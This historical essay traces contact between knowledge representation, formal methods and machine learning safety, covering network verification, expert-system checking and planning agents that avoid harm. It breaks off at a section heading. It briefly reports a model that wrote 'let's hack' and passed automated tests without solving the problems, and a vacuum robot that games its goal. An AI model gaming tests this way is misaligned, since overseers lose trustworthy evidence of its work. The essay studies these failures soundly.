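# Knowledge Representation, Formal Methods and Machine Learning Safety: A History of Contact and Neglect

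## The three research communities and what each means by safety

Researchers in knowledge representation, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), write knowledge in explicit, usually logical, form so that a program can reason with it. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and proving that it does so. Machine learning safety is research on making learned systems, especially neural networks, behave as intended and cause no serious harm. The first two fields are decades older, and people in both worked on the safety of AI systems before machine learning safety had a name. It is unclear how much of that work reached the younger field, or whether more of it would have helped.

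### What each community does

Researchers in knowledge representation build knowledge bases, which are collections of symbolic statements about a domain, along with procedures that infer further statements from them. Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues (2023), in *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, stress that the two are separate, so anyone can correct a fact without changing the inference procedures. In their medical example, the knowledge base records that a drug works against a patient's ailment and that the patient is allergic to drugs of that class. The system therefore withholds the drug and can point to the statements that led to that decision.

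The typical result in this field is a new logic, with theorems about which inferences it permits and how long a computer needs to draw them. Many of these logics exist because everyday knowledge has exceptions. In classical logic, adding facts never invalidates a conclusion. But someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, then withdraw that conclusion on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. Logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way are called non-monotonic. Delgrande and colleagues concede that researchers arguably still cannot fully handle even this example. The field has its own conference series, called KR, and also publishes at the general AI conferences.

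Formal methods start from a program, a circuit or a design. In the standard procedure, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry describe it in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a tool takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. If the answer is no, the tool usually also returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property. Typical results are a proof that a particular design meets its requirements, or a tool that finds such proofs faster. Chip designers use these tools routinely. The work appears at conferences such as Computer Aided Verification, which few machine learning researchers attend.

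Machine learning safety is mostly experimental. Researchers train or attack a model, measure a failure and report how much a remedy reduces it. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divides the field into robustness (withstanding attacks and highly unusual events), monitoring (spotting hazards in a running system), alignment (building models that pursue hard-to-specify human values) and systemic safety (using machine learning against wider risks such as cyberattacks). Researchers publish at the big machine learning conferences, in preprints and company reports and, far more than in the other two fields, on online forums.

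As late as 2021, Albarghouthi wrote in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that verification and neural networks had had "almost no bridges connecting them, until very recently".

### The vocabulary of proof, on a very small network

A neural network is a mathematical function that consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by certain numbers, the weights, adds up the results and applies some simple operation to the sum. Albarghouthi begins with a network that has one input x and computes

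f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1).

It doubles the input, adds one, and replaces any negative result with zero. In a real network, a training algorithm sets the 2 and the 1. It compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a sample of examples and adjusts the numbers until the outputs agree well enough.

A specification is a precise statement of a property that a system must have. For this network, a specification could be that the output is at most 3 for every x between 0 and 1. A proof is an argument that covers every case at once. Here, the proof is that if x is at most 1, then 2x + 1 is at most 3. Testing inputs one by one could not establish this, because there are infinitely many numbers between 0 and 1. Formal verification means finding such proofs for systems or for models of them. If the specification required an output of at most 2, the network would violate it, and x = 1 would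 be a counterexample.

Larger networks require a program to do the search. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy a list of conditions, or establishes that none exist. For example, it can establish that no x between 0 and 1 makes max(0, 2x + 1) greater than 3, which proves that the output never exceeds 3 for inputs in that range.

A verifier is sound if it never reports that an unsafe system is safe, so one that accepted the bound of 2 would be unsound. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer given enough time. Many fast verifiers are incomplete because they compute only an overestimate of the possible outputs. If the overestimate is "at most 5", the verifier must return "unknown" for the bound of 3, even though that bound holds. In knowledge representation, the same terms describe inference. A sound procedure derives only true consequences from true premises, and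 a complete one can derive all of them.

Other tools deal with systems that run indefinitely. Model checking explores every state that a model of the system can reach. (Statisticians use the same term for the largely unrelated task of checking whether a statistical model fits the data.) Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, gives the example of a program whose parts lock shared resources and which must never deadlock, with each part waiting for another. Requirements like this call for temporal logic, a logic for statements about what happens over time, such as "the robot never exceeds the speed limit" or "every request eventually gets an answer".

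A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a formal proof. In 1949 Alan Turing proved on paper that a short program computes factorials. Lean would accept a formal version of that proof only if no step were missing.

### What should a proof about a trained network say?

A doctor can read the rule about allergies and object to it. Comparing the rule with the requirement it serves is manageable because both use much the same words. The owner of a trained network can inspect every weight, and proofs about the network are possible because it is an exact mathematical function. But no single weight means "allergy", so the network can't be read or compared with a requirement in the same way. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "inscrutable weights", and Wing compares a network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that a human would be unlikely to write.

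Proofs about large networks take a lot of computation, but they first need a specification, which can be hard to write. Seshia and colleagues ask how one would specify a module in a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. According to *Generate and Verify* (2020), nobody can write "classifies pedestrians correctly" in a form that a network verifier could analyse. Albarghouthi points out that people train networks for exactly those tasks that they cannot define mathematically. Hendrycks and colleagues list cases that a definition of a stop sign would have to cover, including signs that are tilted or half hidden, and signs that a car should ignore, such as those on a shirt, on the side of a bus, or upside down in the hand of a traffic officer.

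Ordinary software has an easier time of it, because some requirements hold for any program whatever. No program should dereference a null pointer, meaning follow a memory address that leads nowhere, and *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) classes this as an implicit specification that comes free with every system. The nearest thing that networks have is local robustness: the answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. For an image c whose pixels range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), Albarghouthi writes a property that comes to this:

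if every pixel of x is within 0.1 of the same pixel in c, then f gives x and c the same label.

A verifier can check robustness, but robustness does not require the labels to be correct. For example, a network that labelled every picture "cupboard" would be perfectly robust.

Researchers have tried several ways around the gap. Seshia and colleagues would specify the behaviour of the whole car, instead of its vision module, by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from every object. This requirement is easy to write down, but proving it still takes some assumption about how well the vision module works. Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019), in *CAMUS*, prove properties over every scene that a driving simulator could generate. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes training a second network to recognise stop signs and using it as the definition. Wing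 wants the proof to describe the data on which the property should hold, and then asks why anyone should trust that description. Each approach makes a proof possible by moving the informal judgement into the simulator, the second network, the description of the data or the assumption about vision. None provides a general language for stating what a network should do, as temporal logic does for concurrent programs. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) attributes that lack to learning from data, which starts without a specification.

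### Three notions of safety

In formal methods, a system is safe if it meets its specification. The field also uses the term more narrowly. A safety property is a requirement that the system never enter a bad state, and the designer has to define which states are bad.

Knowledge representation has no equally standard definition of safety, but its ideals of good reasoning come close to one. A trustworthy system draws only the conclusions its knowledge supports, gives them up when a new fact undermines them, and can show the reasons for them.

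Machine learning researchers use "safety" in a looser and more ambitious sense, to mean that a system behaves as people intend even where nobody wrote the intention down. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that much current research uses "ensuring that AI behaves as intended" as the working definition of alignment. Definitions that mention an AI's goals and values are also common, but scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have.

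A robot vacuum cleaner shows how the three notions differ. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, describe a machine told to clean up as much dirt as possible and able to empty its own container. It repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. The machine meets its specification, so a verifier would pass it. If it reached the plan by logical inference from its goal, every step was warranted. Something has gone wrong only by the third standard. The Singapore agenda includes a similar recent case, in which a model whose programming work was scored automatically wrote "let's hack" and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems.

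Engineers have long used "verification" for checking that a system was built right and "validation" (Russell and colleagues say "validity") for checking that it was the right system to build. Russell and colleagues explain that no proof can settle the second question, because "beneficial" has no formal definition against which to check the specification. Formal methods researchers know this, and Albarghouthi counts himself among those who think specification is harder than verification. The two fields differ more in where they put their effort than in whether they recognize the problem. Most verification research takes the specification as given, whereas much of machine learning safety research is about finding out what people want.

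The looser notion has a drawback. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) observes that "misalignment" sometimes means a departure from what someone intended and sometimes a harmful result, and that it is easy to reconstruct the intention once the harm is known. It proposes setting the target in advance. A target set in advance is much of what formal methods researchers mean by a specification, though they also state it mathematically.

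### The quarrel over neural networks

The split between readable rules and trained weights predates this safety research. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, Olazaran (1991) reconstructed it partly from interviews with the people involved. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early trainable network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research, while a rival camp of "symbolic" AI researchers treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by rules. Two of the rivals, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, set out to establish the perceptron's limits. In *Perceptrons* (1969) they did so for networks with a single layer of adjustable weights, but offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement" about deeper ones. Most readers took the book as the end of the whole approach. Olazaran argues that this reading resulted from the symbolic camp's victory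 and could not have caused it, and in an article in *Social Studies of Science* ties the reading to the way symbolic AI secured its resources and authority. The dates lend some support, since the network group at Stanford Research Institute had already given up in 1966, when its funding ran out. But Olazaran assumes from the start that technical superiority never explains how a controversy ends, and deeper networks really did lack an adequate training method at the time. When researchers popularised one in 1986, the dispute reopened. The positions have since reversed, and Delgrande and colleagues now admit that knowledge representation has not kept pace with machine learning.

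### Signs of contact and the fates of an idea

If a field can abandon a workable idea for partly social reasons, then neglect alone is poor evidence that the idea was bad. Contact between communities at least leaves traces in citations, joint authorship, shared workshops, shared funding and the adoption of one side's tools by the other. Of these, a citation takes the least effort. In 1994 the AI researchers Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni warned that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe. Russell and colleagues quoted the sentence two decades later, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* quotes it again. These quotations show that the warning spread, but not that anyone used the methods that came with it. Joint papers and adopted tools are stronger evidence of contact, because somebody had to learn the other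 side's language. Workshops and grants bring people together, sometimes with no further result.

Machine learning safety can absorb, reinvent or drop an idea from the older fields. An idea is absorbed if researchers use it and credit the earlier work. The Singapore agenda, for example, uses the terms specification, verification and validation, which its glossary attributes to systems engineering. An idea is reinvented if researchers use it without knowing of the earlier work. Formal methods itself began with a reinvention. *The Symbiosis of Formal Methods and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that in 1967 Robert Floyd rediscovered ideas about proving programs correct that Turing had presented in 1949. Reinvention is hard to establish, because a missing reference may reflect ignorance or only carelessness. An idea is dropped if nobody in the newer field uses it. Dropped ideas leave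 the least evidence, because researchers rarely write papers about methods they did not try.

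## Checking expert systems before use, 1982 to 1995

In the 1980s, the AI programs that worried safety engineers were expert systems. An expert system does a job that normally needs a specialist, such as choosing a treatment or finding the fault in an engine. Most used if-then rules that a programmer had obtained from a specialist. A separate program, the inference engine, decided which rules to apply to each case.

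Developers hardly checked these systems, although anyone can read a rule, which ought to have made them much easier to check than a neural network. NASA, which was interested in expert systems as cockpit aids, commissioned a study from John Rushby of the research institute SRI International. In *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, Rushby (1988) found that such systems generally had no written requirements. Developers added a rule whenever they met a case that the old rules got wrong, and stopped when the program seemed good enough. Users often did not know the correct answer, so a mistake might be discovered only at an autopsy, or when a mechanic took the engine apart.

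The programs could also be unstable. When several rules apply at once, the inference engine has to choose between them, and a small change in the input can change its choice and produce a very different answer. Success on one test case is therefore weak evidence of success on a very similar one. Engineers had no routine for dealing with any of these problems. Because nobody knew how to check the programs, checks weren't required, and so nobody learned how to do them.

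Some people at NASA were more hopeful. *Approaches to the verification of rule-based expert systems* (1987) attributes the difficulty to how people developed these systems, and argues that verification is possible if developers document the requirements properly.

### Finding faults in a list of rules

By then, a program could already look for certain faults without any requirements. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) described a checker for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised physicians on chemotherapy. Earlier debugging tools relied on running test cases and tracing the wrong answers. The new checker examined the rules directly, so the team could use it before the rest of the system worked. It collected all the rules that settle one question, such as the dose of one drug, listed every combination of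 their conditions, and recorded what each rule concluded for each combination.

Five invented rules are enough to show the method:

- A: If blood counts are normal and this is the first cycle of treatment, give the full dose.
- B: If blood counts are normal, give the full dose.
- C: If blood counts are low and this is the first cycle, give 75% of the dose.
- D: If this is the first cycle and blood counts are low, give 75% of the dose.
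- E: If blood counts are low and the patient has recently had radiation, give 50% of the dose.

| Blood counts | Cycle | Recent radiation | Rules that apply | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | first | yes or no | A, B | full |
| normal | later | yes or no | B | full |
| low | first | yes | C, D, E | 75% and 50% |
| low | first | no | C, D | 75% |
| low | later | yes | E | 50% |
| low | later | no | none | none |

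Rules C and D give 75% of the dose to a patient with low counts in the first cycle after radiation, but rule E gives 50%. This is a conflict, and the actual dose depends on which rule the engine tries first. C and D are the same rule in a different order, which is redundancy. A is a special case of B with the same result, which is subsumption. The last row is a missing case because no rule gives a dose for a patient with low counts in a later cycle and no recent radiation.

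Only a conflict is certain to be an error. Redundant rules did no harm in ONCOCIN, which stopped at the first rule that succeeded, unless someone changed one copy and not the other. But in a system that adds up evidence, a duplicate rule counts the same evidence twice. An apparent gap may be a combination that never occurs in a real patient. The checker therefore left the specialist to decide what needed fixing, and for each gap it could print a draft rule with the dose left blank.

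Suwa and colleagues print the checker's results for seven real rules about one drug. It found a conflict, a redundant pair and two missing cases. It also found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. One of its suggested rules made no medical sense, and in working out why, the team realised that several yes-or-no questions were alternative answers to a single question. They give no totals and no evidence of how much the advice to physicians improved.

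Other groups extended the list of faults. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes CHECK, a program for systems built with Lockheed's software. CHECK also looked for rules that depended on each other circularly and for conclusions that nothing else in the system used. By 1992 the subject was mature enough for a survey. *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, by Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, sorts the anomalies into four types and explains them in terms of first-order logic.

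Rushby thought the tools useful but crude. CHECK looked for inconsistency between pairs of rules, so it could miss a contradiction that arises through a longer chain. For example, a system might have one rule that a patient with a fever or a rash may have an infection, and another that a patient with a rash or itching may have an allergy. Further rules prescribe a drug for a suspected infection and forbid it for a suspected allergy. No two of these rules have the same condition and opposite conclusions, but together they both prescribe and forbid the drug for a patient with a rash.

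Formal methods could help with this checking. Kirstie Bellman and Donald Walter had developed a way of examining whole sets of rules, but needed several pages of algebra to find a gap in one example. Rushby gave the same example to a theorem prover at SRI, which could not prove that the rules covered every case. The rules covered readings below 6 and above 6, but in some circumstances did not cover a reading of exactly 6. Once he changed "less than 6" to "at most 6", the proof took a couple of seconds.

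He also doubted that tidying the rules was the best use of time. In a comparison he cited, one expert system for a satellite's power supply had 110 handwritten rules. A checker found seven problems in them, and the system diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated faults. Another system, whose 75 rules a program had generated from a model of the power supply, raised no warnings, diagnosed all 14 faults and took half as long to develop. This was a small test on one satellite, but it supported his advice to give up rule-based systems in critical applications unless the rules were backed by a causal model.

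### How badly may the system perform?

A rule base can pass every such check and still give terrible advice, because the checks compare the rules only with one another. To check the advice itself, engineers needed requirements to compare it with. Rushby proposed separating the requirements that are unavoidably vague from those that are vague only because nobody has written them down.

Service requirements cover everything that does not depend on expertise, such as input format, speed and facilities for explaining answers. The desired competency requirement describes how well the system should do its job, usually by comparison with people. For example, a system might be required to diagnose machine faults as well as the factory's experts do. The minimum competency requirement defines how badly the system is allowed to perform.

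His main example is AALPS, an SRI program that planned how to load tanks, helicopters and other army equipment onto transport aircraft. The best loading plan is hard to define and even harder to recognise. But when the crew drops equipment by parachute, the aircraft has to stay balanced while heavy loads move inside it. This requirement is precise enough for a separate program to check, by computing the centre of gravity at every stage of unloading and testing whether it stays within the limits. A proof about AALPS itself, if anyone could find one, would guarantee the safety of all its plans.

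Engineers can therefore check service and minimum competency requirements much as they check those of other software, with tests, reliability estimates and sometimes proofs. These methods are harder to apply to desired competency because often the only standard is the opinion of human experts. Sorting aircraft into friendly and hostile is a hard case, since the rules already contain everything known about telling them apart, leaving no independent definition to check the rules against. Even there, Rushby suggests, one could require the system to classify an aircraft as hostile if its fire-control radar has locked on to you, whatever else the system infers about it.

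He shows what a proof would involve on a toy expert system that packs groceries. A bag may break at 30 pounds. It is full when it holds 6 large items, 12 medium ones or 24 small ones. Large items weigh at most 4 pounds, and medium and small items at most 2. An empty bag is safe, so it is enough to show that no rule can turn a safe bag into an unsafe one:

- The rule for large items adds them only to an empty bag or one that holds other large items, so the bag reaches at most 6 × 4 = 24 pounds.
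- The rule for medium items works in the same way, and its limit is 12 × 2 = 24 pounds.
- The rule for small items allows them into any bag that is not full. A bag that already holds 14 small items of 2 pounds each weighs 28 pounds, and one more brings it to 30.

The proof fails at the last rule, which exposes a real fault. Testing every possible order of up to 100 items would require about 8 × 10^77 runs.

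At a workshop the same year, Rushby (1988) argued in *Validation and Testing of Knowledge-Based Systems* that for many systems the important question before deployment is "how badly can it fail?" rather than how well it works. The best-known evaluations of expert systems had addressed only the second question.

MYCIN was a Stanford program that advised on infectious diseases. Its evaluators mixed its recommendations with those of nine people, from students to faculty members, and gave them to a panel of experts who did not know which were the computer's. The panel judged MYCIN correct in 65% of cases, and none of the nine people scored above 62.5%. The blind design was good, but the evaluation used only ten test cases, far too few for a lead of 2.5 percentage points to mean much. The score also does not distinguish harmless differences of opinion from dangerous mistakes in the remaining 35%.

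The testing of R1, which worked out configurations for VAX computers, went worse. The plan was for 12 experts to examine its work on 50 orders at a time and to repeat this until it was good enough. Instead, they looked at only the ten most recent orders in each round and accepted R1 after five rounds. Many of the orders were trivial, and the experts disagreed about the right answers. A year later, a human expert was still reviewing R1's configurations and changing 40% to 50% of them. Rushby concludes that such tests are designed to show that a system can work well, when they should be designed to find the circumstances in which it works badly.

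### Writing the specification in logic

A proof about a rule base also requires an exact account of what the rules mean, and the programming languages for expert systems did not have one. For example, one rule might be "if the patient has a fever, give the drug" and another "if the patient has a fever and an allergy, do not give the drug". In standard logic they are consistent, because both are true when nobody has a fever. But an inference engine that applies both to a feverish patient with an allergy produces contradictory instructions. The checking tools' designers had never defined "consistent" precisely enough to settle which sense they meant.

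In *Formal verification of AI software*, Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) formally defined consistency and identified two ways to specify an expert system, each suited to a different class of problem. One is constraint satisfaction, where any answer that meets a list of conditions is correct, as with a balanced loading plan. The other is model inversion, which suits diagnosis. An engineer's model of a machine predicts symptoms from faults, and diagnosis runs the model backwards, so a correct diagnosis is a fault that would produce the observed symptoms.

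They also introduced approximate semantics. A semantics assigns a meaning to each rule, and ideally that meaning matches exactly what the inference engine does with the rule. Real engines made this difficult because their results could depend on the order in which they tried the rules, and they often treated "not" differently from standard logic. An approximate semantics matches the engine less closely but gives each rule a meaning that one can reason about. *Approximate declarative semantics for rule base anomalies*, a later paper that develops a semantics of this kind, still lists the lack of one among the field's main problems.

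NASA then let SRI try the proposals on a real prototype. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, examined 104 rules for diagnosing faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a backpack with thrusters that astronauts used to fly outside their spacecraft. They found errors, and they also found that the system, though presented as an expert system, was hardly AI at all. 73 of the rules only encoded a table of which thrusters should fire, and the system followed a fixed procedure that Rushby and Crow could rewrite in BASIC. The evaluation was therefore inconclusive as a trial of formal methods on AI.

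### Learning left out

Around the same time, NASA's Langley Research Center drew up a plan for tools to check expert systems that lives would depend on. In *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, Johnson adopted Rushby's distinction between minimum and desired competency and called for mathematical proof that a system meets its minimum competency requirements. Langley also planned a tool to find the inputs and constants that a system was too sensitive to.

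The plan excluded several topics, including "validation of learning". Johnson's reasons were that the project had to be feasible on the funding it could realistically expect, and that researchers could tackle the excluded topics only after significant advances in checking other knowledge-based systems. These priorities were reasonable when nobody had a credible method for checking even handwritten rules, but the resulting tools needed rules, or something similarly explicit, to work on.

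Rushby's report already contained a hint that fitted models might compete with written knowledge. In a study of hailstorm forecasting, a simple equation fitted to 75 past cases had a skill score of 0.36 on a larger set of 453, almost matching an expert system's 0.38. Rushby recommended further study of such equations, partly because they required so few resources.

### Why the work faded

The checking methods had trouble spreading even while expert systems were popular. In the early 1990s NASA's Johnson Space Center and IBM surveyed developers and found that fewer than half of the projects had any documented requirements. *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, by French, Culbert and Hamilton, describes a four-day workshop they taught in response. When they called a sample of the students several weeks later, most had not yet had occasion to use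 the material. They then worked directly with two NASA projects and included minimum competency among the techniques they recommended.

One project, a monitor for the space shuttle's electrical systems, produced draft requirements, but the team does not seem to have kept to the approach after the advisers left. The other was meant to assess prototypes for the space station's control centre, but none was checked for correctness, largely because the station's design had changed in the meantime. French and colleagues call the results "moderately successful at best". They blame their short stay of six to eight months and the lack of any process requiring small, fast-moving projects to continue.

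In 1995 *Guidelines for the Verification and Validation of Expert System Software*, by Miller, Hayes and Mirsky, gave the US nuclear regulator and the electricity industry at least eight volumes of advice, so a shortage of guidance can't have been the main problem. Some of the demand for such guidance probably disappeared because developers could rewrite successful expert systems as ordinary software. For the first flight test in Johnson's plan, the developers had written a simple control-panel program as rules and then recoded it in C. AI was also moving towards trained networks, which had no explicit conditions and conclusions to list in tables.

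Minimum competency does not have that limitation, because it concerns what a system does rather than how it stores its knowledge. Knowledge engineers were still recommending it in 2001, when *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods* repeated the division into minimum and desired requirements and again used vehicle loading as the example. In work on learned systems, Seshia and colleagues would require a self-driving car to keep a minimum distance, which is a requirement of the same form. The similarity is poor evidence of borrowing, since Rushby himself remarked that his minimum requirements had much in common with ordinary engineering safety specifications, and later researchers could have started from those.

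The idea is also harder to apply to a car than to a loading plan. The plan lists what is on board and where it goes, so a checker can calculate the balance directly, but any check on distances depends on the car's vision module.

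## Planning agents that must avoid harm, 1994 to 2009

An AI planner is a program that takes a goal and a list of actions, each with a written description of its effects, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. An engineer can check the resulting plan before anyone acts on it, as with a loading plan. In the early 1990s, Oren Etzioni's group at the University of Washington connected a planner to real computers, where a bad plan could destroy someone's work.

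Their program, Rodney, was a "softbot", or software robot, which carried out requests by issuing Unix commands. It could, for example, compress all large files that nobody had changed for a week. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, Etzioni, Lesh and Segal describe a hazard they had to design around. If a user wants to know which file is named "core-dump", a planner that treats this as an ordinary goal may rename the user's paper "core-dump", because a file with that name would then exist. If the user then deletes core-dump, the paper is lost. To prevent this, they gave Rodney one kind of goal for finding out a fact and another for making it true. They also added a "hands-off" goal that let users forbid Rodney to delete any files.

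A ban on all deletion is too strict for an agent that must free disk space. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) sought a more flexible constraint. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and must obey orders unless they conflict with this First Law. In one of their scenarios, a robot repairs a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

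Weld and Etzioni asked how to formalise harm, how an agent could avoid it with a practical amount of computation, what the agent should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves. They considered several existing approaches. A utility function, which ranks states of the world from worse to better, can express fine distinctions, but the agent may have to examine every plan to find the best one. An agent could use a general temporal logic to prove each action harmless before taking it, but this was also too slow. Engineers could build safe behaviour in by hand, but they would have to repeat the work for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm. Weld and Etzioni chose to restrict what a user could say about harm so that an ordinary planner could handle it.

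### Safety before orders, orders before tidiness

Their first type of constraint, dont-disturb(C), tells the agent never to make the statement C false. Let W0 be the state of the world when the agent receives its order, and Wj the state after its jth action. A plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every object that C might be about,

if C is true in W0, then C is true in Wj.

Suppose C says that other people cannot read Gore's files. If one of those files is already readable when the agent starts, the agent only has to avoid exposing the others.

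Ordinary constraints on behaviour can contradict one another, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether they do. Any set of dont-disturb constraints is consistent, because if the agent does nothing, whatever was true in W0 stays true and every constraint is satisfied. Weld and Etzioni even allow dont-disturb(P and not P), which they interpret as an order to leave P as it is. Under their definition, however, that constraint forbids nothing, since "P and not P" is never true. A user could get the intended effect by writing dont-disturb(P) and dont-disturb(not P) separately. Consistency guarantees that the agent can always obey its constraints, but not that it can do anything useful while obeying them.

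For many things, it is enough if the agent puts them back when it has finished. The constraint restore(C) covers closing drawers, hanging up phones and recompressing files. It compares W0 with Wn, the state after the last action:

if C is true in W0, then C is true in Wn, or the goal itself implies that C is false.

A dont-disturb constraint overrides the user's orders, as Asimov's First Law does, so the softbot should refuse an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting valuable files. A restore constraint gives way to an order. If a user's command would leave one file uncompressed, Weld and Etzioni think the agent should assume that the command overrides the user's general wish for tidiness.

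### Deleting paper.tex

Their main example uses a constraint that applies to every file f:

dont-disturb(f is on backup tape, or f exists as a file).

The user asks for more disk space, and the planner considers the command that deletes paper.tex. Before adding any action to a plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with each constraint and works out when the effect would violate it. Deleting paper.tex violates this constraint if paper.tex is not on tape. The planner therefore needs one of four repairs:

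1. **Disavow.** If the effect was already true in W0, the action does no new harm and the planner can add it. This fails, because paper.tex existed in W0.
2. **Confront.** Some actions have a harmful effect only in certain circumstances, and the planner can add a subgoal of preventing those circumstances. This fails too, because the command deletes the file in any circumstances.
3. **Evade.** The planner can make sure that the condition for a violation is false. It adds the subgoal that paper.tex be on tape, and achieves it by archiving the file before deleting it.
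4. **Refuse.** If the planner cannot archive the file, it drops the deletion and looks for another way to free space.

The resulting plan archives paper.tex to tape and then deletes it. A plan that also wiped the tape would violate the constraint, which must hold after every action. But the constraint rules out only what its wording covers, so it would allow a command that emptied paper.tex, since the file would still exist.

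Each check is quick, taking time proportional to e × c for an action with e effects and a constraint with c elementary statements. The effect on the whole search is harder to predict. Refusing some actions leaves fewer plans to examine, which can save time, but a safe plan may be much longer than an unsafe one, and the planner may search forever.

The planner deals with tidiness after it has finished the plan. It adds a cleaning goal for each restore constraint that the plan breaks, and checks the cleaning actions as well, since wiping a countertop may drop crumbs on a clean floor. If it cannot achieve one of these goals, it drops that goal and tries the next. This is more lenient than the definition, which allows a mess only if the order requires it. For instance, the planner might choose a method that makes a permanent mess when another method would have made none. Weld and Etzioni knew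 of this flaw but had not met it in practice, partly because most actions in their examples were easy to reverse, such as compressing a file.

### A static world and complete information

The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing changes except through its own actions, and that every action has exactly the effects in its description. These assumptions did not hold in Rodney's environment. Etzioni and colleagues point out that no agent knows the names of all the files on all the machines it can reach, and that users constantly rename and delete files. If the agent wrongly believes that paper.tex is on tape, it will treat the deletion as safe.

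Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, warned that different plans for the same goal may have different "side effects", a term reinforcement learning researchers later used for the same problem. They conceded that their safety ideas were "preliminary and as yet unimplemented". They supported these ideas with definitions, an algorithm and an analysis of the computation it requires, but did not test them on the working softbot.

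Weld and Etzioni thought the most important assumptions to weaken were that the world is static and that the agent has complete information. They also asked whether these constraints were the right way to represent harm, how the safety of agents relates to software safety in general, and whether an agent could make trade-offs without lengthy calculations of utility. Resource use was another difficulty. An agent making an omelette has to break eggs, but to find the plan that breaks the fewest, it might have to examine every plan, which Weld and Etzioni had wanted to avoid.

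They had only a partial answer to their question about protecting people from themselves. The constraints could extend to other agents, so that the softbot would clean up after a user, Sam, and try to stop Sam from deleting files. But the softbot does not know what Sam is trying to do, so it might tidy up while Sam is still working. It might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent. They suspected that users would find this vigilance "extremely annoying".

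### Agents that learn after the proof

Diana Gordon (later Diana Spears), at the US Naval Research Laboratory, answered the call to arms with work on agents that learn. Engineers can verify an agent's plan before they deploy the agent, but the proof may no longer hold once the agent changes the plan, and the agent may not have time to wait for a new proof. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Gordon therefore asked which changes need no new check, and how to speed up the check for the rest.

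She replaced the First Law with properties that a program can test, such as "never delete a user's file". Her agents' plans are finite-state machines, each with a fixed set of states and conditions that determine which actions trigger a transition between them. In her example, a rover collects samples on another planet and passes them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. One required property is that the second rover never delivers while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Another is that whenever the first rover has delivered something, the lander eventually receives a delivery. A model checker confirmed that the initial plans had both properties.

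The agents then learn by making small changes to their plans. Gordon proved which types of change are safe when there is a single plan, whether for one agent or for a group:

| Change to the plan | "Never" properties | "Eventually" properties |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a transition, or narrow its condition | preserved | preserved |
| Move a condition to another existing transition, or make the agent stay in its current state | preserved | recheck |
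| Add a transition, or widen its condition | recheck | recheck |

Deletion is safe because removing a transition from a plan can only reduce the set of action sequences the plan permits. If every sequence had the property before, every remaining sequence still has it. So if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can drop transmission from its plan without a new check. But a plan that permits no sequences also has every property, and Gordon left detecting such useless plans to later work.

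An agent that learns to stay where it is performs no action that was previously out of reach, so it cannot break a "never" property. But it may stay forever, and then something that should eventually happen does not. If several agents each change their own plans, deletion remains safe, but learning to stay put can break even a "never" property, because one agent's staying can bring the group into a combination of states that it could not reach before.

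For the remaining changes, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change could affect. She timed them on randomly generated plans for three agents with up to 45 states each. The largest speedup was for changes that widen the condition on an existing transition. On the larger plans, a full check of an "eventually" property after such a change took 2,871 seconds on average, while a test designed for this type of change took about six millionths of a second. The test is sound but incomplete, and 33% of its predictions on the smaller plans and 50% on the larger ones were false objections to safe changes. Gordon argued that the agent could try many other changes in the time saved.

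The half-billion figure is a best case. When agents with separate plans made arbitrary changes, rechecking the larger plans was about 230 times faster than a full check for "never" properties and about eight times faster for "eventually" properties. The plans were also random and had no task to accomplish, so the timings don't measure whether agents could still learn anything useful while avoiding the changes that the test rejected. The proofs apply only to explicit plans, in which each learning step is a small, visible edit, whereas training a neural network adjusts many weights at once.

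### Proving that an action is permissible

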